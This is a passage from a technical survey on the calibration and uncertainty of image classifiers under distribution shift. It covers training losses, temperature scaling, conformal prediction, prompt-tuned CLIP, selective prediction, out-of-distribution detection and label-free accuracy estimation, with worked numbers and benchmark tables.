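Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied calibration under more realistic shifts than artificial corruption. Their eight tasks include Camelyon17's tissue slides, wildlife camera images, unseen subtypes from BREEDS, mammograms from different scanners, and photographs replaced by clip art, paintings and sketches. For each task, they trained six architectures from scratch and fine-tuned four foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad collections of data), including CLIP and DINOv2. They also fine-tuned a fifth foundation model for the four medical tasks. They used five training losses in each case, which produced 240 models trained from scratch and 180 fine-tuned models.

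The first loss is the usual cross-entropy. The others discourage high confidence in different ways:

- Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the right class with (1 − λ) + λ/C, where C is the number of classes, and gives each other class λ/C. With λ = 0.05 and 17 classes, the targets are 95.3% and 0.3%.
- Entropy regularisation rewards the network for spreading its probability over more classes.
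- Focal loss multiplies the loss −log p by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the right class. At p = 90% and γ = 3 the factor is 0.001, so the network gains almost nothing by becoming surer.
- The fifth loss combines label smoothing with entropy regularisation.

Among models trained from scratch and not recalibrated, the combined loss had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On the two BREEDS tasks, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither of its components was as reliable alone. After recalibration, however, no loss was consistently better than cross-entropy, so someone who plans to recalibrate can train with cross-entropy.

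Roschewitz and colleagues tested each of these losses with ten corrections applied after training. The most useful idea was to add pictures unrelated to the task when fitting the correction. They added close-ups of textures, about a tenth as many as the held-out images, gave each a target of equal probability for every class, and fitted the temperature on both kinds of picture together. Across all eight tasks, corrections fitted this way gave the best calibration under shift. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shift, which sets a separate temperature for each image.

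In the three-class example, adding a tenth as many texture pictures with the same logits raises the best temperature from 2 to about 2.2, which lowers confidence from 63% to 60%. The network would then be three points underconfident on ordinary images and 15 points overconfident, instead of 18, on the harder ones. The textures lower confidence on all images, which improves calibration where confidence was too high, without helping the network detect a shift.

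The results fit that interpretation. It made no difference whether the textures resembled the task's images, as they do for photographs, or not, as for mammograms. On five of the eight tasks, better calibration under shift came with worse calibration on ordinary images, where the ECE was sometimes substantially higher. Someone who expects mostly familiar images may reasonably prefer the ordinary temperature.

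An alternative is to fit the correction on shifted images, if they resemble those the classifier will later encounter. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that earlier proposals to use randomly altered held-out images, or images from several known sources, depend on this resemblance. They also tested a method that adjusts the temperature by how far an image's features lie from familiar ones. This method helped considerably on mammograms, made some corrections worse on tissue slides and changed little on three other tasks.

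Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever correction they received. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because a Vision Transformer pretrained as DINOv2 was better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch, and larger models trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated than smaller ones. Recalibrating with textures still improved the foundation models. On six of the eight tasks, temperature scaling with textures gave them the best calibration averaged over ordinary and shifted images. Some of their advantage may come from sketches or paintings in their pretraining data, which would have made the shift smaller for them.

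Ensembles of three models improved calibration on both ordinary and shifted images, and here the advice about textures reverses.

| What the user has | Best approach under shift | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One network, no recalibration | Train with label smoothing and entropy regularisation | Often worse calibration on ordinary images |
| One network, with recalibration | Fit the temperature with added texture pictures | Worse calibration on ordinary images in five tasks |
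| Several networks | Fit each one's temperature on ordinary images, then average | Worse calibration on ordinary images in five tasks than when scaling after averaging |

The order of the last two steps matters because averaging calibrated networks lowers confidence without lowering accuracy. This makes the ensemble somewhat underconfident on ordinary images, so its accuracy can fall somewhat under shift before it becomes overconfident. Fitting a temperature after averaging removes that margin. Including textures in the fitting set probably lowers an ensemble's confidence too much, since averaging has already lowered it. The best results came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, each with its own temperature.

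### Returning a set of classes

Conformal prediction leaves the probabilities as they are and returns a set of classes, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it on ImageNet with a target of 90% in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

The standard version gives each of 1,000 labelled calibration images a score of one minus the probability of its true class, and sets α to the 901st smallest score. For a new image, it returns every class with a probability of at least 1 − α. If α is 0.95, the picture with probabilities of 84.4% for cat, 11.4% for dog and 4.2% for fox gets the set {cat, dog}.

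The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely. The new image's score is therefore equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places, so the chance that it is among the lowest 901 is 901/1,001, just over 90%. This holds even for a badly calibrated network, though such a network returns larger sets.

The coverage guarantee holds on average, not for each class or each calibration set. On ordinary ImageNet images, a ResNet-152's prediction sets contained the right class 90.1% of the time and averaged 1.8 classes. Across 1,000 random draws of calibration images, only 54.7% gave a threshold that reached 90% coverage on the remaining images.

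Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. Corrupted images tend to have higher scores than clean ones, so too many of them exceed the 901st calibration score. When Long and colleagues calibrated on clean images and tested on ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise, coverage fell from 87% at severity 1 to 50% at severity 5, compared with the 90% that exchangeability would have guaranteed.

Shift-aware versions raise the threshold in advance. The version in *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) assumes that every score may change by up to η, and a share ρ of them by any amount. With η = 0.002 and ρ = 0.02, it takes the 923rd smallest score instead of the 901st and adds 0.002. Long and colleagues strengthened the guarantee to hold for at least 90% of calibration sets, not just on average, by taking the 955th score and adding 0.002. A third version accounts for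 the limited number of calibration images by adding a further 0.02 to the threshold instead of taking a larger score.

The table shows results for mild motion blur (severity 1) over 200 draws of calibration images.

| Version | Average coverage | Draws that reached 90% | Median set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 |
| Shift-aware, on average | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 |
| Shift-aware, for most calibration sets | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 |
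| Shift-aware, with a larger fixed addition | 96.7% | 98.0% | 10.7 |

The last version returned all 1,000 classes in 34% of the draws. Scores can't exceed 1, and the threshold is often already close to 1. If the threshold α is 0.995, a class needs a probability of at least 0.5% to enter the set. Adding 0.002 to α lowers the required probability to 0.3%, and adding 0.005 admits every class. Taking the threshold from further up the list of scores enlarges the sets more gradually.

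These results are good for mild damage, but the researchers chose η and ρ so that the second version in the table would reach 90% at severity 1. The strengthened version kept its guarantee up to severity 2 for noise, blur and fog, and every version lost coverage as severity rose further. The guarantee depends on the user's guess about the size of the shift, and a cautious guess produces sets too large to be useful.

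Other ways of building prediction sets fail differently. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024) tested a method called APS, which adds classes in order of probability until their total passes a threshold. APS largely kept its coverage on shifted ImageNet datasets by returning many more classes. A variant that penalises large sets returned smaller sets but lost coverage. Larger sets are probably the better failure for a person reading the output, because they at least show that something is wrong.

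### Prompt-tuned CLIP models

CLIP needs a different kind of correction because people often adapt it without changing its networks. Prompt tuning replaces the words "a photo of a" before each class name with a few vectors and trains them on, say, 16 labelled images per class. Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues found in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) that prompt tuning tends to make CLIP underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on new ones. The table gives averages over 11 datasets for CoOp and MaPLe, two of the seven tuning methods they tested.

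| Version of CLIP | ECE on tuned classes | ECE on new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| CoOp | 6.4 | 12.5 |
| CoOp with temperature scaling | 3.0 | 9.5 |
| CoOp with the new training loss | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| MaPLe | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| MaPLe with temperature scaling | 2.9 | 7.3 |
| MaPLe with the new training loss | 2.8 | 4.2 |

Temperature scaling again worked on images from the distribution it was fitted on and much less well on others. For MaPLe, it worsened calibration on new classes. The new loss rewards a large, consistent margin between the score of the correct class and that of the highest-scoring wrong class. It also keeps the mean and spread of the class names' text embeddings close to those of the original CLIP, which mattered most for new classes.

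Calibration had less room to improve on ImageNet's shifted sets. MaPLe's ECE averaged 3.2 points over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, and the new loss lowered it to 2.8 with nearly the same accuracy (68.4% compared with 68.6%). Most of that reduction came from ImageNet-R. Two earlier corrections that pull the logits back towards CLIP's original range raised the average ECE to 5.4 and 5.8.

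Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026), in *M-PFT*, work with the angles between text vectors instead. Their loss pushes each class's vector away from its nearest neighbour and holds it near its zero-shot position. If two class vectors are an angle θ apart and CLIP's scale is τ, the ratio of their probabilities can't exceed

$$e^{2\tau \sin(\theta/2)}$$

With τ = 100 and an angle of 1° between two class vectors, the odds between the classes can't exceed about 5.7 to 1, so CLIP can't be more than about 85% confident in either one. At 20° the limit is too high to matter, so this explains underconfidence only where two vectors point in nearly the same direction. In tests with nine tuning methods and 15 datasets, the new loss lowered the average calibration error on new classes and left accuracy about the same.

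Test-time prompt tuning uses no labels. It makes altered copies of a single test image, keeps the 10% on which CLIP is most confident, and adjusts the prompt to make the average prediction across them more decisive. Higher confidence is therefore almost the goal. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang et al., 2026) reports that on ordinary ImageNet images the method raised accuracy from 66.7% to 68.9% but also raised ECE from 2.0 to 10.6 points.

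Their remedy is a temperature that needs no labelled images. For each test image, they choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's confidence on the altered copies closest to zero-shot CLIP's confidence on the same copies. Combined with averaging over the original image and its copies, this lowered the average ECE on the four shifted ImageNet sets from 11.9 to 5.4 points and raised accuracy from 60.7% to 63.0%. However, because the method uses zero-shot CLIP as its reference, the corrected model will tend to be overconfident on the same kinds of images as zero-shot CLIP.

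Changing the tuning objective may work better. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) trains the prompt to match targets built from the altered copies and reports an average ECE of 3.6 points on shifted sets, compared with 5.0 for zero-shot CLIP.

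## Using confidence to abstain, spot unknown objects and estimate accuracy

People use confidence scores to reject doubtful answers, detect objects outside a classifier's list of classes, and estimate its accuracy on unlabelled images. More accurate classifiers are usually better at detecting unknown objects. They also tend to give fewer wrong answers when allowed to abstain, but mainly because they make fewer errors before any answers are rejected. Across hundreds of ImageNet models, accuracy is almost unrelated to how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy estimates from unlabelled images are often good for corrupted images but poor where models rely on spurious features.

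### A risk-coverage curve in numbers

A classifier that may abstain answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, plot the error rate at every coverage for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10. The network gets about 5% of the pictures wrong when it answers all of them and about 0.5% wrong when it answers only the most confident 80%. For 10,000 pictures, that means:

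| | Pictures | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 8,000 | 40 | 0.5% |
| Rejected | 2,000 | 460 | 23% |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

The threshold catches 460 of the 500 errors. The price is 1,540 right answers that someone now has to check by hand.

The response rate accuracy curve that Hendrycks and colleagues used for ImageNet-A is the risk-coverage curve with accuracy in place of error and coverage renamed "response rate". The area under the accuracy curve (AURRA) is therefore one minus the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC).

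The curves of two networks can cross, so the better choice may depend on the accuracy a user needs. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the best Vision Transformer that Galil and colleagues tested is 95% accurate on its most confident 80% of answers and 99% accurate on its most confident 47%. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, doesn't get above 95% at any coverage, because too many of its most confident answers are wrong. A smaller Vision Transformer has lower overall accuracy than EfficientNet-V2-XL but stays above 95% at every coverage below 50%. A user who needs more than 95% accuracy could therefore use the smaller Transformer for just under half the pictures, but couldn't use EfficientNet-V2-XL at all.

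### Accuracy and ranking in 523 classifiers

Galil and colleagues measured 523 publicly available ImageNet classifiers on the ordinary validation photographs. The AUROC for using confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones ranged from 77% to 88%, with a median of 85%. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with AUROC (rank correlation 0.03) and with calibration.

Within a family of similar networks, accuracy is often correlated with ranking or calibration, but the correlation can be positive or negative. In this table, a positive number means a family's more accurate networks did better at ranking or calibration.

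| Family | Networks | Accuracy and error ranking | Accuracy and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.16 | −0.29 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.28 | −0.22 |
| Vision Transformer, most successful training methods | 31 | 0.84 | −0.17 |
| XCiT, another transformer | 28 | −0.68 | 0.89 |
| XCiT, trained by distillation | 28 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 15 | −0.70 | −0.45 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 9 | 1.00 | −0.63 |

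The overall correlations are therefore near zero partly because opposite trends cancel out. This helps explain why smaller studies, which each cover only some of the families, disagree about whether better networks are better calibrated.

Distillation, which trains a network to copy the outputs of another (its teacher), improved both ranking and calibration more than any other training method in the comparison. It often helped even when the teacher was poor at both. Galil and colleagues don't know why. More pretraining data helped less reliably. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K slightly improved calibration but tended to lower AUROC. A large transformer pretrained on four billion images had an AUROC of 87.7%, compared with 88.5% for a smaller one pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

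Temperature scaling also improved the ranking in most of these models. With two classes it can't change the order of the answers, but with 1,000 classes it can, because confidence depends on all the logits. Suppose one picture has two classes with logits of 5 and 4 and all the others far lower, while another has a top logit of 8 and 999 classes at 0. Their confidences are 73% and 75%. At a temperature of 2, they become 62% and 5%, so the order reverses. The models whose ranking improved mostly had a temperature below 1. A temperature above 1, the usual correction for overconfidence, tended to worsen the ranking.

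These results compare different models on the same ordinary photographs. When the photographs change, a single model's accuracy and confidence ranking can both get worse, as they did on Su and colleagues' unseen subtypes.

### Choosing a score for abstention

Jaeger and colleagues argue that the way researchers test failure detection has three flaws. Separate research communities use incompatible measures, so they rarely compare methods. Most tests cover only ordinary images or only unknown classes, leaving out corrupted images, images from new hospitals and unseen subtypes. Finally, tests of unknown-class detection measure how well a method spots unusual images, although the stated purpose is usually to catch the classifier's mistakes. These tests therefore penalize a method for accepting an unusual image that the classifier gets right, and reward it for accepting a familiar one that the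 classifier gets wrong.

Their remedy is to use AURC as the main score and test every method on many kinds of shift. ConfidNet, an added network that learns to predict the probability of the true class, shows why the choice of score matters. It had a higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than averaging over dropout. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and its AURC on CIFAR-100 was lower (6.7% compared with 7.3%), so a user would have met fewer undetected errors with it.

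Galil and colleagues disagree about AURC, because accuracy can dominate it. In their example, model A predicts share prices with 95% accuracy and the same confidence every time. Model B is right only 40% of the time but always gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. An investor who follows B's confident 40% never loses, while one in twenty of A's predictions fails whatever the threshold. For a model with accuracy a and perfect ranking,

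$$\mathrm{AURC} = 1 - a + a\ln a$$

which works out at 23% for model B. Model A's AURC is 5%, so the measure prefers A. Subtracting the best AURC possible at each model's accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem. For two models with no ability to rank their answers, one with 20% accuracy and one with 80%, the differences are 0.32 and 0.18, although neither ranks better than the other.

They also respond to the criticism that AUROC rewards inaccurate models. The model with the highest AUROC among the 523 was the fourth most accurate, and the correlation of 0.03 shows that AUROC doesn't generally favor poor classifiers. This is a good answer for finished models from public collections, but it doesn't settle cases like ConfidNet, where a change in training changes the errors that the score has to rank. Both groups accept that the dispute matters less to someone with a definite requirement, who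 can measure coverage at the required accuracy, or accuracy at the required coverage.

Jaeger and colleagues found that no specialised method consistently beat plain softmax confidence, with or without dropout, across the realistic range of shifts. A Vision Transformer usually had a lower AURC than a convolutional network. On tissue slides from a new hospital, for example, its AURC was 6.3%, compared with 14.3% for the convolutional network. Jaeger and colleagues attribute the lower AURC to higher accuracy, since confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions about equally well in both networks.

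### When rounding spoils the ranking

When a network is very confident, rounding can erase part of the ranking of its predictions by confidence. If the top logit exceeds the second by 20 and the rest are negligible, the confidence is 99.9999998%, and a lead of 25 brings it even closer to 100%. In the usual 32-bit format, both round to exactly 1, so the two predictions tie even though their logits ranked one above the other.

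Jaeger and colleagues repeated their measurements with 64-bit numbers. The convolutional network's AUROC barely changed, but the Vision Transformer's rose sharply.

| Ordinary test images | Convolutional network, 64 bits | Vision Transformer, 32 bits | Vision Transformer, 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 85.9% | 94.9% |
| BREEDS | 92.2% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| SVHN, photographed house numbers | 92.9% | 83.6% | 88.1% |

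The Vision Transformer was the more accurate network on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 and BREEDS, it seemed worse at ranking its errors with 32-bit numbers but was better with 64-bit numbers. Some reports that accurate networks rank their errors poorly may therefore be due to rounding. On SVHN, however, the Vision Transformer still ranked its errors worse with 64-bit numbers.

### How ImageNet-O works

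To test the detection of unknown classes, Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O from ImageNet-22K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1k. They removed the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes, kept images that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence, and selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. One shows a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which isn't an ImageNet-1k class but somewhat resembles the triceratops, which is. Earlier tests had used textures, scenes or synthetic blobs, which a detector can reject because they look nothing like ImageNet photographs.

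The detector has to separate these 2,000 pictures from 10,000 ordinary validation photographs, 50 from each of 200 known classes. It sorts all 12,000 pictures by confidence and flags those with the lowest confidence first. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that are unknown, and recall is the share of the 2,000 unknown pictures flagged so far. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which averages precision over all levels of recall.

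If confidence contained no information, precision would stay at about 2,000/12,000 = 16.67% no matter how many pictures were flagged, so this is the chance level. A score can be lower than chance. For example, flagging every known picture before the first unknown one would give 8.8%.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% | 15.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% | 16.1% |
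| ResNet-50 | 2.17% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% | 18.0% |
| ResNeXt-101, wider version | 10.2% | 20.5% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% | 24.8% |

The two scores rise together, but detection improves slowly. DeiT-base is only eight points above chance on a scale that goes to 100%.

The filtering makes this relationship hard to interpret. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong, and ImageNet-O of pictures that it classified too confidently. A network that works differently from ResNet-50 will avoid some of both kinds of mistake, so its two scores can rise together even if accuracy and detection are unrelated on pictures that weren't selected this way. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) reports that ResNet-50 did worst on ImageNet-O of the 525 classifiers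 tested, many of which beat it by a wide margin.

The pictures are also hard for networks that weren't used to filter them. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 in the table separately, and it scored below chance, as did AlexNet and DenseNet-121. These networks assigned slightly higher confidence to the unknown objects than to ordinary photographs. The table is therefore good evidence that networks of that period shared mistakes about unknown objects, but weak evidence that accuracy improves detection. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K raised its AUPR to 21.9%, but that dataset overlaps with ImageNet-O, so some of the objects were no longer new to the network.

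### Three ways to score unfamiliarity

Detectors of unknown objects differ mainly in the part of the network they use. The simplest uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the confidence score. This score is low when several classes are about equally likely, but it does not reflect the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards.

The energy score keeps that information by computing

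$$S(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit for class k, and a low value marks the image as unfamiliar. (By convention, energy is the negative of this sum.) Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 84.4% and an S of 4.17. Logits of 1, −1 and −2 give the same confidence, because the differences between them are the same, but S is only 1.17. If unknown objects produce small logits for every class, S can reveal them where confidence can't.

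The third approach uses the network's internal features. It finds the average feature vector $\mu_k$ of each class in the training images and measures the Mahalanobis distance from a new image's features h to the nearest average:

$$D(x) = \min_k \sqrt{(h-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_k)}$$

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the features vary within classes, so a difference of 3 counts three times as much in a feature with standard deviation 1 as in a feature with standard deviation 3. An image can be far from every class even when the network predicts a class with high confidence.

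A score that detects unknown objects well can be poor at finding wrong answers. The table gives AURC (lower is better) for the Vision Transformer that Jaeger and colleagues tested. The largest logit is closely related to the energy score, which exceeds it by at most log K. In the rows with unknown objects, every answer about an unknown object counts as an error, and the classifier's mistakes on known objects are left out.

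| Test | Maximum probability | Largest logit | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary pictures | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, unseen subtypes | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 objects as unknowns | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| House numbers, with some digits as unknowns | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| Camera traps, with some species as unknowns | 26.7% | 27.1% | 36.0% |

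Feature distance was the best of the three at detecting unknown CIFAR-10 objects and digits, but the worst at detecting unknown species. On unseen subtypes, its AURC was more than twice that of plain confidence. The classifier may label an image of an unseen subtype correctly even if the image has unusual features, so rejecting every unusual image discards correct predictions.

In 2026, Su and colleagues tested whether any of the three types of score could at least flag unseen subtypes. All of them did so only weakly, so the energy score and feature distance don't make up for confidence's weak response to this kind of shift.

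### Known objects in tests of unknown ones

Many tests of unknown-object detection contain objects that the classifier should recognise. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) looked for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 400 random pictures from each of the common test sets for detecting unknown objects with ImageNet classifiers.

| Test set of supposedly unknown objects | Pictures showing a known class |
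|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Galil and colleagues' selection from ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some class names overlap, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, a known object appears in the background. One supposedly unknown picture shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet class. A Vision Transformer recognised the pole with high confidence, which counted as a detection error. A ResNet-50 failed to recognise the pole, had low confidence and was scored as correct for rejecting the picture.

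Such pictures put better classifiers at a disadvantage. Suppose a fifth of the "unknown" pictures really show known objects, and a perfect detector gives them the same range of scores as ordinary photographs. Its AUROC would be 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. If two detectors score near 90%, the difference between them could come entirely from how they treat the mislabelled pictures.

Removing the known objects also improved the measured performance of some methods more than others. Bitterwolf and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of ordinary photographs, then measured the share of unknown objects it wrongly accepted. On a cleaned sample of Species, that share fell by 25.6 percentage points for maximum probability and by 33.2 for feature distance.

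The NINCO test set has 5,879 pictures of 64 kinds of object, each checked to make sure it contains no known classes. Even on these clean pictures, many of the eleven detection methods tested did not consistently improve on maximum probability. Pretraining on larger datasets generally helped, especially for methods that use internal features, but results depended heavily on the kind of pretraining. Many detectors, including some that did well on photographs, also failed on simple artificial images of the kind a broken camera might produce.

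*Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) divided classes from ImageNet and Places365 into known and unknown by how similar in meaning they were to the training classes. Different ways of measuring that similarity led to different conclusions about which detectors worked well.

### Do more accurate classifiers detect unknown objects better?

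Galil and colleagues gave each of the 525 classifiers its own test, to avoid building one around a single network's errors. They took classes from ImageNet-21K that aren't in ImageNet-1k and measured the classifier's average confidence on 150 pictures of each. Classes with high average confidence are hard for that classifier to detect as unknown. They sorted the classes by difficulty, formed groups of 1,000 classes at eleven levels, and tested the classifier on 50 other pictures per class.

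Accuracy was the best predictor of detection, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, that correlation dropped to between 0.34 and 0.43, and the ability to rank errors on ordinary photographs became the better predictor (0.54 to 0.77). A user choosing between two highly accurate classifiers can therefore predict detection better from how well they rank errors than from their accuracy.

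This is much better evidence than comparing ImageNet-A with ImageNet-O, because no single network chose the pictures. But Bitterwolf and colleagues counted known objects in 38.2% of the sampled pictures in this collection. These pictures tend to lower the scores of better classifiers, so the true correlation with accuracy may be higher than 0.65.

At the hardest level, every classifier was close to chance. Some of these classes are nearly impossible to tell apart by eye. Every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroy butterflies as monarchs, a listed class that differs mainly in lacking the viceroy's black line across the hind wings. That is a failure in an insect survey, which needs the distinction, but probably not in a photo album.

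Zero-shot CLIP detected unknown objects well at the easier levels without any training on ImageNet's labels. But CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures, which usually include the "unknown" objects, so these are missing only from the list of class names it is given.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled images

A hospital with thousands of new scans but no diagnoses can't measure a classifier's accuracy directly. It could estimate accuracy by assuming that it has fallen by the same number of points as the classifier's average confidence. This estimate can be far too high when the new images show subtypes that weren't in the training set. Su and colleagues' ResNet-50 had 91.0% accuracy on the subtypes in its training set, and its average confidence fell by 11.2 points on new ones. The method would predict 79.8% accuracy on the new subtypes, but the true figure was 60.7%.

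Average thresholded confidence estimates accuracy from the share of new images above a confidence threshold, instead of from their average confidence. The threshold is set so that the share of labelled ordinary images above it equals the classifier's accuracy on them. If accuracy is 90% and 90% of these images have confidence above 62%, the threshold is 62%. If 74% of the new images exceed it, their estimated accuracy is 74%. The classifier needn't be calibrated, but the share of images above the threshold must still match accuracy after the shift. It wouldn't for the unseen big cats, which the ResNet-50 misclassified with high confidence.

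The agreement method needs several classifiers. For each pair, one measures how often the two give the same answer on ordinary images and on shifted ones, which requires no labels. On many shifts, these agreement rates follow nearly the same line as the accuracies do when both axes use the probit scale. One can therefore fit the line to agreement,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agreement}_{\mathrm{shifted}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agreement}_{\mathrm{ordinary}}) + b$$

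and use the same a and b for accuracy. Suppose pairs that agree on 90% of ordinary images agree on 76% of shifted ones, and pairs that agree on 80% drop to 60.5%. The line then has a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.575, so a classifier with 85% ordinary accuracy should have about 68% accuracy after the shift. If all the classifiers rely on the same spurious feature, however, they can agree on wrong answers, and the estimate will be too high.

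### Where the estimates fail

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted test sets, using 1,444 trained models. For each test set, they calculated the rank correlation between each method's scores for the models and the models' true accuracies, and counted a method as effective if this correlation was above 0.7.

| Test set | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Effective methods out of ten |
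|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| ImageNet-C, highest severity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.74 | 0.93 | 4 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Camera traps (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert), worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

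These methods are less useful than their high correlations suggest. On ImageNet-V2, a model's ordinary accuracy already predicts its rank almost perfectly, so an estimate from unlabelled images adds little. A new method would be most useful on Camelyon17, where ordinary accuracy predicts rank poorly, but both of these methods did badly there. Rank correlation also doesn't measure how close the estimated accuracies are to the true ones, so a method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still score 1.

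For the three datasets with strong spurious correlations, Yu and colleagues tested only the group where models usually do worst, such as blond men in CelebA. They suggest that models are overconfident on these groups. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women may confidently label a blond man "not blond", and that wrong answer is then counted as correct in the accuracy estimate.

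To check whether any narrow group causes this problem, they tested five methods on single classes from PACS, which have no such built-in correlation. The methods worked about as well as on ordinary shifts, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. This supports the explanation, though PACS also differs from the other datasets in ways besides lacking a spurious feature. The true rankings on the worst groups are also uncertain. CelebA's worst group has only 180 test images, so a model's measured accuracy can easily be off by several percentage points.

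One method failed in a more predictable way. It compares the mix of classes a model predicts with the mix in the labelled ordinary images, and estimates lower accuracy when the two differ more. Its rank correlation on Waterbirds was −0.96, meaning it ranked the models in almost exactly the reverse of the right order. This is probably because the worst group consists entirely of waterbirds, which make up only about 23% of the training pictures. A model that recognises 90% of them predicts a mix much further from 23% waterbirds than one that recognises 60%, so the better model gets the lower estimate. The change in class frequencies is enough to cause this, whatever the background.

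Better pretraining helped some methods of estimating accuracy and hurt others. On PACS, thresholded confidence became more reliable as Yu and colleagues moved from supervised pretraining to CLIP, while agreement worked best with supervised pretraining. They also compared a ResNet-50 with a larger Vision Transformer, and most methods did worse on the transformer. These results give little evidence that accuracy is easier to estimate for stronger models.

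If someone can provide labels, a simple alternative is to label a small random sample and measure the model's accuracy on it. With 200 pictures, the margin of error is at most about seven percentage points, even if the model is confidently wrong. To measure accuracy on a rare group this precisely, all 200 pictures have to come from that group.
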